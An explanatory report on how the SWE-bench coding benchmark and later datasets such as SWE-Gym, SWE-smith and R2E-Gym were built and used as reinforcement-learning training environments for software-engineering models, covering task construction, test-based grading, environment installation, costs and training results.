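# SWE-bench's conversion from evaluation into reinforcement-learning training infrastructure

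## SWE-bench tasks and how they can serve as a training reward

SWE-bench is a benchmark for measuring how well AI language models can repair and extend real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it at Princeton University from 2,294 problems that programmers had already reported and solved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the problem report and the project's code from before the solution, then writes a change to the code. It gets credit if the project's own automatic tests then pass.

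From late 2024, researchers and AI companies began using tasks in SWE-bench's format to train models as well as to test them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. This was an easy step because a benchmark that scores attempts automatically already contains most of what such training needs.

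### Issues, pull requests, patches and tests

A repository is a folder that holds a project's code, with its history recorded by the program Git. Each recorded change is called a commit, and anyone with a copy of the repository can restore the code as it was at any earlier commit. Many open-source projects publish their repositories on the website GitHub, where users can also file issues, which are written bug reports or feature requests. Django, a framework for building websites, keeps its issues on its own site. In a typical small one, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django's check on new usernames accepted names ending in an invisible line break. The check used a search pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python has the little-known effect of also allowing a final line break.

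To fix such a fault, someone submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can discuss and then merge into the code or reject. The change is a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add. The Django patch replaced the dollar sign with a stricter end marker.

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Well-run projects expect new tests along with a fix, so that the fault cannot come back unnoticed. Reviewers take these tests seriously. During the review of the Django fix, one reviewer objected that its tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. SWE-bench depends on this practice because it means that thousands of past faults already have tests that check whether the fault is gone.

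### From a solved issue to a graded task

Jimenez and colleagues first downloaded about 93,000 pull requests from the 12 projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (indicated by a phrase such as "fixes #24") and that changed at least one test file. This left 11,407 candidates. They then split each pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a gold patch, which contains all other changes and serves as the reference solution. The issue's title and text became the problem statement, excluding any comments made after the programmer's first commit because those might reveal the answer.

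Jimenez and colleagues next filtered the candidates by running their code. For each one, they installed the project as it stood before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, which shows that the fault existed and that the patch removed it. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that behaviour that already worked still does. The researchers discarded a candidate if installation failed or if no test went from failing to passing. They also discarded candidates whose first run ended in an error suggesting that the tests called a function that only the gold patch introduces, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. About one pull request in forty passed every filter, leaving 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from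 Django.

Installation took the most manual work because old versions of a project need old versions of other packages. The researchers went through the documentation and worked out a Python version, a list of dependencies and an install command for each release of each project. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, and the average gold patch touches 33 lines. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

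One of the simplest tasks comes from xarray, a library for labelled tables of numbers with several dimensions. A user noticed that when xarray prints a summary of grouped data, the first line ends in an unnecessary space. The space was harmless, but the automatic style checker in the user's project flagged it. The issue shows the faulty output but does not name the function responsible. Jimenez and colleagues gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained, the issue and the one file that needed editing, but did not tell it which line to change. SWE-Llama found the function that builds the summary and deleted the space.

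The evaluation program then graded the model's patch without any human judgement. It reset the repository to the commit before the human fix, installed it, added the hidden test patch, applied the model's patch and ran the tests. All ten fail-to-pass tests, which concern the printed summary, passed, and so did the sixteen pass-to-pass tests. The model's patch was identical to the gold patch, but this did not affect the grade because the program never compares the two.

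A task from the astronomy library astropy went the other way. Astropy could read a certain kind of data file only if the commands in it were in capitals, and a user asked for lower case to work too. Claude 2, a model that Anthropic released in 2023, found the search pattern with the capitals in it and retyped it in lower case. Files with capitals, which had worked until then, no longer matched. The patch failed the fail-to-pass test and broke existing tests as well. (The human programmer had told the pattern to ignore case.)

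The grading rule fits in a line. Write F for a task's fail-to-pass tests, P for its pass-to-pass tests and p for the submitted patch:

r(p) = 1 if every test in F and every test in P passes after p is applied, and r(p) = 0 otherwise.

A patch scores 0 if it is too badly formatted to apply, even after an automatic repair attempt. A required test missing from the results counts as a failure. The resolve rate, the headline figure for a model, is the average of r over all tasks.

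SWE-bench gives no partial credit, which matters more for training than for testing. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, 1,078 of its patches applied, and 110 of those resolved their issue. Another 26 passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something else, and 35 passed only some. Those 61 patches received the same 0 as the 907 that passed no fail-to-pass tests.

### What reinforcement learning needs

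Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the firms that build training tasks for them, describe four components of reinforcement learning on language models: a task, a set of actions the model can take, an environment in which those actions have effects, and a grader that scores the result. Training uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful strategies become more likely. Barber and Denain's first example of an environment is a code repository with a bug to fix and tests to pass, and SWE-bench has all four components.

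| Reinforcement learning needs | SWE-bench has |
|---|---|
| A task | The issue text and the repository at the commit before the fix |
| Permitted actions | In 2023, writing one patch; with later scaffolds, also opening files, editing them and running commands |
| An environment that can be reset | An installation of the right version of the project, which Git returns to the same commit before every attempt |
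| A grader | The hidden fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, with a score of 0 or 1 |

The actions available to the model were the least developed part at first. In the original experiments, a search program picked some files, and the model read them and wrote a patch in one attempt. It could not run anything. Jimenez and colleagues suggested that a model with access to an execution environment could try its fix against the existing tests and then decide whether to keep editing. Scaffolds, programs that give a model tools and a loop for working in a repository, soon made this possible.

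Tasks also became easier to reset. Reinforcement learning usually requires many attempts at the same task, and they are comparable only if each begins from the same state. Since June 2024, the SWE-bench team has run its evaluations in containers, which package a project with everything it depends on. Each task gets its own container, so one attempt cannot affect the next. This setup requires at least 120 gigabytes of free disk space, according to SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide*.

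In 2023, SWE-bench's format was ready for training, but models solved too few of its tasks to learn efficiently from them. Barber and Denain explain that common training algorithms learn by comparing attempts at one task, so a model learns nothing if its attempts all fail or all succeed. Several of their interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent on a task, or one success in 64 or 128 tries. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96 percent of all SWE-bench tasks when a search program chose its files. Training a model of that strength on these tasks would have produced a great many attempts that earned no reward.

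### The first training set and SWE-Llama

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench together with about 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests for training. They took these pairs from 37 Python projects outside the benchmark's 12, so that a model could not learn the test answers during training. They also dropped the benchmark's requirement that a pull request change tests, which made the training set eight times as large as the benchmark.

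The researchers fine-tuned CodeLlama, an openly available model for code, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower kind of data. Each training example contained instructions, an issue and the files that the human programmer had edited, and the model learned to produce the gold patch. The researchers left out the longest examples, which left about 10,000. Training the larger model took 47 hours on eight graphics processors, a modest amount of computing even then.

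SWE-Llama, the version of CodeLlama with the extra training, had mixed results. CodeLlama without that training mostly produced placeholder text or unrelated code. The larger SWE-Llama resolved 3.97 percent of the tasks when it received exactly the files that needed editing, close to Claude 2's 4.80 percent. When a search program chose the files, its rate fell to 0.70 percent. Every file in the training examples was one that the human had changed, and Jimenez and colleagues suspect that this taught SWE-Llama to edit whatever it received. An ordinary search returns many files that need no change.

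The 19,000 pairs had no executable environments and no tests to separate a working patch from a broken one. The model could only learn to imitate the human-written patches, because there was no way to check whether a different patch it wrote would have worked.

In one task from requests, a library for fetching web pages, the program crashed when it received a certain kind of text string. The human programmer converted the string with a helper function from the project, while SWE-Llama used Python's ordinary conversion function. The model's patch passed all 81 tests, so the grading rule treats the two patches as equally good. Imitation training would have counted the model's patch as wrong wherever it differed from the human's. A reward based on tests lets a model learn from solutions that no human wrote and from its own failures, but someone has to build a working environment for every training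 task. SWE-Gym, from late 2024, provided such environments for real GitHub issues.

### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

A reward of 0 is informative only if the patch was wrong, but in SWE-bench, patches that scored 0 were often correct. Some tests check for details that the issue never mentions, and some issues are too vague for anyone to know what the tests will require. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the creators of SWE-bench tried to remove such tasks, because OpenAI wanted a dependable measure of how far models can act on their own.

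OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience, who first had to pass a trial on tasks its own engineers had labelled. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 randomly selected SWE-bench tasks. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would take to fix the issue, and could flag other serious defects. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer rated it 2 or 3 on either question.

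The filtering was deliberately strict. Reviewers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1 percent for unfair tests, and the filtering removed 68.3 percent overall, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500. The final set still has only 45 of these long tasks, compared with 196 that should take less than fifteen minutes.

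GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, resolved 33.2 percent of the Verified tasks with the best scaffold, compared with 16 percent on the full benchmark. Part of the increase comes from an easier mix of tasks. But OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of the same estimated length, which fits its view that the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. These effects are hard to separate completely because a clearly written issue is also easier to solve.

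The work took more than 5,000 separate reviews, or about ten for each task in the final set. That much reviewing is practical for a benchmark that the whole field will use, but it would be hard to repeat for a training set with many thousands of tasks. Unfair tests also do a different kind of harm in training, because they reject correct solutions and so push the model away from them.

### Main releases, 2023 to 2026

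The dates for April to August 2024 follow the SWE-bench team's own list of news.

- October 2023: Jimenez and colleagues publish SWE-bench, along with the 19,000 training pairs and SWE-Llama.
- April 2024: the team releases SWE-agent, a scaffold for working in repositories.
- June 2024: the evaluation program moves into containers.
- August 2024: OpenAI and the SWE-bench team release SWE-bench Verified.
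- Late 2024: SWE-Gym appears, a training gym of real issues with runnable environments.
- May 2025: the SWE-bench-Live project releases 1,319 tasks from recent issues, each with its own container image.
- September 2025: Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, publishes SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 longer tasks by the count of the software firm Tessl.
- February 2026: in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company gives up reporting Verified scores and recommends SWE-bench Pro.
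- May 2026: the SWE-bench team releases ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch.
- July 2026: OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) puts the share of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro at about 30 percent.
- September 2026: Claude Opus 5 leads Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking with 97.0 percent, and the testing firm no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

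## SWE-Gym: real GitHub issues with runnable environments

SWE-Gym is a training environment built from 2,438 real GitHub issues, each with a container in which the project's code and tests already run. Pan, Wang and colleagues first released it in December 2024. Their paper, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2025), describes how they built it, largely with SWE-bench's own scripts, and how much an openly available model improved after training on it. The hardest part was getting years-old code to run, which the scripts did not cover. The team did most of this work by hand, and later projects have mainly tried to automate it.

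### From 358 repositories to 2,438 tasks

Pan and colleagues first searched GitHub for Python projects that dated from before July 2022 and had more than 500 stars (user bookmarks) and more than 500 pull requests, among other criteria. They found 358 repositories. Running SWE-bench's extraction script on all of them produced 64,689 raw task instances, more than three times the 19,000 training pairs that came with SWE-bench.

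Like those pairs, the raw instances came without executable environments, and nobody knew whether their tests could distinguish good patches from bad ones. Pan and colleagues therefore picked 11 repositories that were not in SWE-bench and had many instances each, and set out to make those instances run.

They first grouped the instances by project release, because instances from the same release can usually share one installation. They extended SWE-bench's script for this to handle more ways of recording a version number. For each instance, they then worked out the dependencies by hand from the project's requirements files, automated test scripts and documentation, as these stood when the issue was written. Finally, they used SWE-bench's validation script to run the tests with and without the gold patch, and kept an instance only if the patch made more tests pass.

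That left 2,438 tasks. The work took about 200 hours of the researchers' time and 10,000 CPU core hours, or a little over a year on a single core. The containers take up 6 terabytes, about 2.5 gigabytes per task.

SWE-Gym's tasks are somewhat harder than SWE-bench's, and models consistently score lower on them. The average gold patch edits 70 lines in 2.5 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files on SWE-bench. Nearly a third of the tasks come from a single library, pandas, which is used to analyse tables of data.

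### Why old code is hard to install

Most Python projects depend on dozens of external packages, and many do not record which versions they need. Suppose a project from 2019 specifies a package without a version. An installer run in 2024 fetches the newest version, which may lack a function that the old code calls. The tests then fail for a reason unrelated to the issue. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a later benchmark built from old repositories, reports other causes, including packages that are no longer available and system libraries that the project's files do not list.

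Python has no universal installation method, so what works for one project often fails for another. Pan and colleagues spent about 18 hours on each of their 11 projects. At that rate, the other 347 would have taken more than 6,000 hours, and the 11 were favourable cases because each setup served many tasks. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that building environments takes most of the manual effort in producing such datasets.

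Skipping the difficult projects would have been cheaper, but Pan and colleagues worried that it would bias the training set toward simple software.

### Training on successful attempts

To test whether the tasks were useful for training, Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt them. The models worked in OpenHands, a scaffold that provides a command line and a file editor but no fixed workflow. Of about 6,000 trajectories, 491 passed the tests, 424 from GPT-4o and 67 from Claude. The successful trajectories averaged about 19 turns and covered only 294 different tasks.

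The researchers then used rejection-sampling fine-tuning to train Qwen-2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, on those 491 trajectories. With one attempt per task, the model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose at every model size.

| Model size (weights) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| 14 billion | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | 20.6% |

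These scores are now of historical interest, since the best models of 2026 resolve more than 90 percent of the same tasks, but the gain is still large for fewer than 500 training examples. When Pan and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on a quarter, a half and all of the trajectories, it kept improving. They concluded that it was limited by the compute needed to sample more attempts, not yet by the number of tasks.

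Part of what the model learned was probably how to work in the scaffold. Before training, the largest version got stuck on 29.4 percent of the Verified tasks, repeating the same action at least three times in a row. Training cut this to 23.8 percent. Results on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, suggest the same thing. The untrained model resolved 3.0 percent in OpenHands but 19.0 percent in Moatless Tools, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed stages, so it could already fix a fair number of bugs when guided. Training raised its OpenHands result to 15.3 percent.

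In this training, the model learned to imitate other models' attempts that had passed the tests. Failed attempts were left out, so it could not learn from them what to avoid. This was not yet full reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, including the failures.

### A verifier model to choose among attempts

Models do not give the same answer every time, so a model that fails a task once may solve it on a later try. When the 32-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, at least one was correct on 42.8 percent of the tasks. But someone using the model on a new bug has no hidden tests to show which attempt, if any, is correct.

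Pan and colleagues trained a verifier model to make the choice. They started from the same Qwen model and showed it complete trajectories from SWE-Gym, including the issue, every command and its output, and the resulting patch. The model had to answer yes or no to whether the attempt had solved the task, with the correct answer determined by running SWE-Gym's tests. The training data contained 1,318 successful trajectories and as many failures, drawn from GPT-4o, Claude and the fine-tuned Qwen model.

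In use, the verifier's answer becomes a score between 0 and 1. If P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the verifier gives to the two answers, then

r = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

and the system submits the attempt with the highest r. With 16 attempts per task, this raised the resolve rate from 20.6 to 32.0 percent, then the highest score for a system whose weights anyone could download. A perfect choice would have given 42.8 percent, so the verifier captured about half of the possible gain. It also made each answer roughly 16 times as expensive, which makes 32.0 percent a poor comparison for scores from a single attempt.

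With eight attempts per task, a verifier trained only on GPT-4o's and Claude's trajectories levelled off at about 22 percent, while one trained on the mixture reached about 27 percent. One plausible reason is that a verifier has to recognise the mistakes of the model it is judging, and GPT-4o makes different ones.

### When the model trained on its own attempts

Because imitating stronger models has limits, Pan and colleagues also tried training the model on its own successful attempts. The fine-tuned 32-billion model attempted every SWE-Gym task six times and succeeded 868 times. They added these successful trajectories to the original 491 and retrained the base model. The resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3 to 8.7 percent, despite almost three times as many successful examples.

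Training the model on its own successes worked slightly better with Moatless Tools. The model made 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks, trained on the successful attempts, and repeated the process. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.0 to 10.0 percent over two rounds. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 19.0 to 19.7 percent, a difference of two tasks, and then stopped improving.

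A model succeeds mostly on easy tasks, so training on its successes mainly has it practise what it can already do. Pan and colleagues limited this by keeping at most two successful trajectories per task. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 62 trajectories chosen this way worked about as well as all 172. The researchers suspected that a proper reinforcement-learning algorithm or a stronger starting model would do better, and left both for later work.

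The cloud-computing company Nebius had more success at about the same time, as it reported in *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. Its researchers used open models to collect 80,036 trajectories over several rounds, with each round's best model producing attempts for the next. They found that adding data without careful filtering was a poor strategy, because models also copy the clumsy steps that successful attempts can contain. They removed trajectories with loops, syntax errors and badly formatted commands. Pan and colleagues chose their examples mainly by whether the tests passed, which may help explain their drop, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

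### Automating the installation

Nebius also built its own training tasks, in a dataset called SWE-bench-extra, using a much cruder approach to installation. Its researchers adapted SWE-bench's scripts to follow the same steps for every project. The scripts installed Python 3.8, some common tools, the project and any test requirements it listed, then ran the tests. The researchers discarded a task if anything failed, which left 6,411 of about 110,000 candidates.

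Nebius's dataset is more than twice the size of SWE-Gym and needed almost no manual setup, but its projects are much smaller, averaging about 15,000 lines of code compared with about 340,000 in SWE-Gym. Pan and colleagues had warned of this bias toward software with simple dependencies, and Nebius acknowledged that its script misses projects that need an older version of Python or do not list their dependencies properly.

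Nebius's next dataset, *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), replaced the standard script with instructions tailored to each project. A language model found the files that explain installation, such as the README, and wrote an install recipe from them. If the recipe failed, the model read the error messages and tried to correct it. Once an installation worked, the system recorded the exact version of every package so that it could rebuild the same environment. The method produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31 percent of repositories, and the dataset has 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories. Other groups have since copied the method, including for the training environments in *daVinci-Dev* (2026).

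Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the ratings that OpenAI's reviewers had given for SWE-bench Verified, then used it to label the new tasks. The model was a weak substitute for human review. It matched the human label 67 percent of the time on whether the tests were fair and 79 percent of the time on whether the issue was clear. The second figure is about what it would have scored by calling every issue clear.

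SWE-Factory, also from 2025, split the installation work among several cooperating model agents and extended it to Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. It also simplified grading. Test programs in different languages print their results in different formats, and someone normally has to write code to read each one. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, SWE-Factory instead relies on the exit code, a number the program returns when it finishes, which is zero if everything passed. With a small, cheap model, SWE-Factory turned 337 of 671 issues into valid tasks, at about five cents each.

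In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) put a model inside a container, where it tried to install the project, read the errors, changed something and tried again until the tests ran. They compared this agent with a fixed sequence of setup steps on 103 tasks in ten languages for which people had already written a correct setup. With one try, the fixed sequence reproduced the human result 12.1 percent of the time, and the best version of the agent 27.1 percent. With ten tries, the fixed sequence reached only 15.7 percent, while the agent reached 62.7 percent.

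SWE-rebench V2 has 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 languages, with Python and Go the most common. Badertdinov and colleagues started from 29.5 million pull requests and discarded most of them before installing anything, because they lacked tests or a linked issue. They then gave an agent one try at installing each of 21,692 repositories, and it succeeded in about a fifth. The model calls for this would cost about $1,900 at commercial prices, or nine cents per repository. Building and checking the tasks took 26,400 machine hours, and the containers fill 26 tebibytes.

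They also released more than 120,000 further tasks without ready-made containers. These come from pull requests with no linked issue, so a model wrote each problem statement from the pull request's description and code. This risks giving away the answer. In a check of 509 such statements, 23 percent revealed some detail of the implementation, but only 2.4 percent gave away the solution outright.

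It is less certain that all these tasks make good training material. Badertdinov and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on them, which they say would have needed much more infrastructure. They had seven models attempt 300 of the tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 25.2 percent on the first try. Flaws in the tasks caused some of the failures. The dataset includes automatic warnings about such flaws, for example tests that require a name that isn't in the issue. In a small sample, the open model GLM-4.7, given three tries per task, solved 34 percent of the tasks without a warning and 6 percent of those with one.

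### Sharing environments to save space

Storage had become a separate problem by this time. The survey distinguishes the resources needed to make a task runnable once from those needed to run it again for every attempt, which grow quickly in reinforcement learning. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) addressed both in *SWE-Next* by sharing environments. Because a project's dependencies change more slowly than its code, they built one environment per project per quarter and copied in the right version of the code when a task started. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) similarly builds environments for at most ten pull requests per repository and runs the other pull requests in the nearest environment.

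SWE-Next also does without GitHub issues. An earlier project, *R2E-Gym* (2025), had named SWE-Gym's reliance on human-written issues and tests as a limitation. SWE-Next runs a project's tests just before and just after each merged pull request, and keeps the pair of versions if at least one test goes from failing to passing and none gets worse. A model can then write the issue text from the code change and the failing tests. Liang and colleagues checked 102,582 pairs in 30 hours and kept 2,308, or 2.2 percent, all in Python and from 311 repositories. Their environments occupy 639 gigabytes, and they estimate that a separate environment for every pair would have needed about 31 terabytes.

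Liang and colleagues then repeated the SWE-Gym experiment with newer teachers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, and about 3,700 trajectories. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights reached 30.0 percent on Verified in one attempt, compared with the 20.6 percent that Pan and colleagues got from a model more than twice as large. Better teachers and more examples probably explain most of the improvement. Liang and colleagues credit the quality of their tasks, but their evidence is weak. When they compared SWE-Next with R2E-Gym using the same teacher and 400 trajectories from each, the resolve rates were 8.2 and 7.8 percent, a difference of two tasks out of 500.

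| Training set | Released | How it gets old code to run | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | Researchers install each release by hand | 2,438 | Python |
| SWE-bench-extra | Late 2024 | One standard script, failures discarded | 6,411 | Python |
| SWE-rebench | May 2025 | A model writes a recipe from the project's files | 21,336 | Python |
| SWE-Factory | 2025 | Several model agents share the work | 337 in its main test | 4 |
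| SWE-rebench V2 | February 2026 | An agent experiments inside a container | 32,079 | 20 |
| SWE-Next | March 2026 | One shared environment per project and quarter | 2,308 | Python |

*SWE-Universe* (2026) reports 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories, over 300 times as many as SWE-Gym. Model developers also build their own collections. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open Chinese model, describes more than 10,000 environments built from real issues in nine programming languages.

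Installation remains unreliable. *EnvAgent* (November 2026) still described it as a bottleneck for training coding agents. On a test of 54 repositories, its specialised system built a working environment for 43.5 on average, while the general-purpose coding agents Codex and Claude Code managed 23.5.

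## SWE-smith and R2E-Gym: generating tasks automatically

SWE-smith is a set of tools that makes training tasks by putting new bugs into working code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used it to produce 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects, about twenty times as many as SWE-Gym. Four of the paper's ten authors had worked on SWE-bench, including both of that benchmark's lead authors. R2E-Gym, also released in April 2025, uses real code changes but has models write the missing tests and issue texts. Later projects let the model being trained invent its own bugs.

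### One installation per project

Yang (2025) recalls in *Introducing SWE-smith* that collecting pull requests for SWE-bench took one week and building the environments took ten. Each task needed an installation that matched the age of its code. But the effect of a pull request from 2021 is usually still present in the 2025 code, so undoing the change in the current version can recreate the old bug. The project then needs only one installation, which any number of bugs can share.

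SWE-smith sets up an environment before creating tasks for it, whereas SWE-bench's builders found a task first and then tried to make an environment for it. Yang and colleagues chose popular Python packages outside SWE-bench's 12 projects and had a model in the SWE-agent scaffold install the latest version of each package and run its tests. This cost an average of 72 cents per project. One researcher then spent about seven minutes per project reading the model's record and working out the correct installation and testing steps. If more than 80 percent of the tests passed, the team turned the installation into a container. The researcher gave up on 17 projects.

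### Four ways to make a bug

Language models write some of the bugs. In a variant called LM Modify, OpenAI's o3-mini receives a working function and adds a subtle logical error. The prompt includes suggestions, such as shifting the end of a loop by one, and forbids comments pointing out the bug, which the model otherwise tended to add. In LM Rewrite, the model receives a file with the body of one function missing and rewrites it from the function's name and description. The prompt doesn't ask for a mistake, but about a third of the rewrites break a test.

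A program creates other bugs without a model. It converts a function into a syntax tree, which represents each condition, loop and calculation as a separate branch. It then makes random changes of 13 kinds, such as deleting a loop or swapping the two halves of an if-else, and converts the tree back into code. Another method combines several existing bugs from the same file or folder into one harder task.

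The last method reverses real pull requests. A model receives the changes from a pull request and the current version of each affected file, then rewrites the files without those changes. Reversing the changes with Git usually failed because the surrounding code had moved. To check the method, Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 of SWE-bench's Django tasks. They recovered 92, and 84 of those broke exactly the same tests as the originals.

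| Method | Tasks | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38 cents | 3 |
| LM Rewrite | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93 cents | 24 |
| Syntax-tree changes | 15,641 | 40.2% | 0 | 5 |
| Combined bugs | 10,092 | 96.9% | 0 | 11 |
| Reversed pull requests | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53 cents | 14 |

For every candidate, the system applies the change, runs the project's tests and keeps the bug only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. It also discards changes that make the tests run for more than two minutes. The broken tests become the task's fail-to-pass tests, and the others become its pass-to-pass tests.

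This only works where a project has good tests, since a bug in untested code goes unnoticed. When the SWE-bench team (2026) extended SWE-smith to JavaScript, only 6,099 of 35,697 candidates passed the check. The most productive project was a mathematics library with a lot of arithmetic and thorough tests. Half of the 74 projects produced no passing candidates, often because the software misread their test results or their code had too few places to insert a bug.

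Finally, a model writes the issue text. Its prompt contains the bug, the code of one failing test, the error output and a random issue from SWE-bench Verified. The model has to explain how to reproduce the problem without giving the cause or naming the test, and to imitate the sample issue's style, including any rambling or poor formatting. The training issues therefore copy the style of the benchmark later used to evaluate the trained model.

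### One small bug from start to finish

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a calendar library has a function that checks two dates, then subtracts the start date from the end date and returns the number of days between them. The library is installed in a container, and all 300 of its tests pass.

The program converts the function into a syntax tree, finds the subtraction and swaps its two sides. It then converts the tree back into code, and the function now returns the start date minus the end date. The system saves this one-line difference as the bug patch and runs the tests. A test that checks the number of days between 1 March and 8 March gets −7 instead of 7 and fails, as does one other test. A test that compares a date with itself still passes, because the answer is 0 either way. The task therefore has two fail-to-pass tests and 298 pass-to-pass tests. If no test had covered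 the function, the system would have discarded the bug, as it does with more than three quarters of such swaps.

A language model then writes an issue reporting that the day count is negative, with a short script that prints −7 and a note that the user expected 7. The model being trained receives the issue and the broken library. The reference solution reverses the bug patch, but any patch that passes all 300 tests earns the reward.

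Unlike in SWE-bench, the two failing tests are still in the library, where the model can find and run them. Yang and colleagues therefore consider SWE-smith's tasks unsuitable for evaluation in their current form, though deleting those tests from the model's copy would be simple.

### What the tasks cost

The SWE-smith dataset cost about $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours to build, and its containers occupy 295 gigabytes. That comes to roughly 2.7 cents, 1.4 seconds of labour and 6 megabytes per task. SWE-Gym needed about five minutes of labour and 2.5 gigabytes per task.

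The $1,360 understates the full cost because it includes issue texts for only about 10,000 of the bugs. At 2.5 cents each, the remaining texts would cost about another $1,000, which is still very little.

Yang and colleagues also compared the two approaches on the web framework Flask. Producing SWE-bench's 11 Flask tasks had taken an estimated 38 hours of work. With LM Modify, SWE-smith produced 267 tasks in 47 minutes, including installation, for $2.47.

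### Training on SWE-smith

Yang and colleagues trained their model with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as Pan and colleagues had done with SWE-Gym. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks and succeeded 36 percent of the time. The researchers kept 5,016 successful trajectories, at most three per task, and trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-Coder model on them. Its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7 to 40.2 percent with a single attempt per task, a record for an open model at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2 percent in the same scaffold.

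SWE-Gym had brought the same Qwen model to 20.6 percent, but with a tenth as many trajectories as Yang and colleagues used. When they trained on only 500, they got 28.2 percent, less than a point above R2E-Gym with the same number. The comparison with SWE-Gym is still uneven, because GPT-4o had produced most of SWE-Gym's trajectories, while Yang and colleagues gave 800 of their 1,000 tasks to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

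SWE-smith then varied one factor at a time, using a smaller model with 7 billion weights. When trained on 507 trajectories from a single type of bug, the model solved 9.2 percent of Verified with reversed pull requests, 8.8 percent with LM Rewrite, 8.6 percent with syntax-tree changes and 5.7 percent with LM Modify. The margins of error are nearly two points, so the first three are effectively tied. Training on deliberately planted errors seems to help less than training on the errors a model makes while trying to write correct code. LM Modify supplied over a third of the dataset, but only 11 of the 5,016 trajectories in the final training set.

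The wording of the issue affected the scores less. Training on the original human-written issues gave a score of 7.8 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for model-written issues, 7.3 percent for issues that consisted of a failing test and its output, and 6.4 percent for fixed templates. The differences were all within the margins of error.

Including a failing test in the issue did, however, change how the trained model worked. The model trained on ordinary model-written issues tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of the 500 Verified tasks, compared with only 127 for the model trained on issues containing a test. A failing test already reproduces the bug, so Claude had little reason to write a script to do so, and the smaller model learned to skip that step. It still needed the step on SWE-bench, where issues do not include the grading test.

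The score also rose with the number of projects. With 700 trajectories drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects, each doubling added roughly the same amount. This suggests that 128 projects may matter more than 50,000 tasks. Task difficulty had no clear effect. Models trained on four sets of tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest, scored 12.4, 10.8, 13.6 and 12.2 percent.

### R2E-Gym: real changes with generated tests

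Jain, Singh and colleagues built *R2E-Gym* from individual commits instead of pull requests so that they could use more of a project's real history, including the many changes that have no issue or tests of their own. They selected small commits, with at most five code files and 100 edited lines, and screened them further with a language model. Installation was still partly manual, with scripts that tried combinations of package versions until one worked.

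If a commit came with suitable tests, the researchers used those. Otherwise, they gave a model the correct patch and had it write tests. They produced the issue texts by back-translation, which means giving a model the answer and asking it to write the question. Models given only the code change wrote vague descriptions. Adding the failing tests and their error messages made the descriptions much more precise.

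One of the resulting issues concerns aiohttp, a library for web programs. It reports that the route name "test.test:test" causes an error, although the rules allow both dots and colons, and it includes code that shows the problem. Another, for an image library, is less successful because its title gives the cause of the bug, which is that the program calls one function before another. The model did this despite an instruction not to reveal the solution.

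R2E-Gym has 8,135 tasks, 4,578 of which come from projects that are not in SWE-bench. Jain and colleagues collected 3,321 successful trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then resolved 34.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task.

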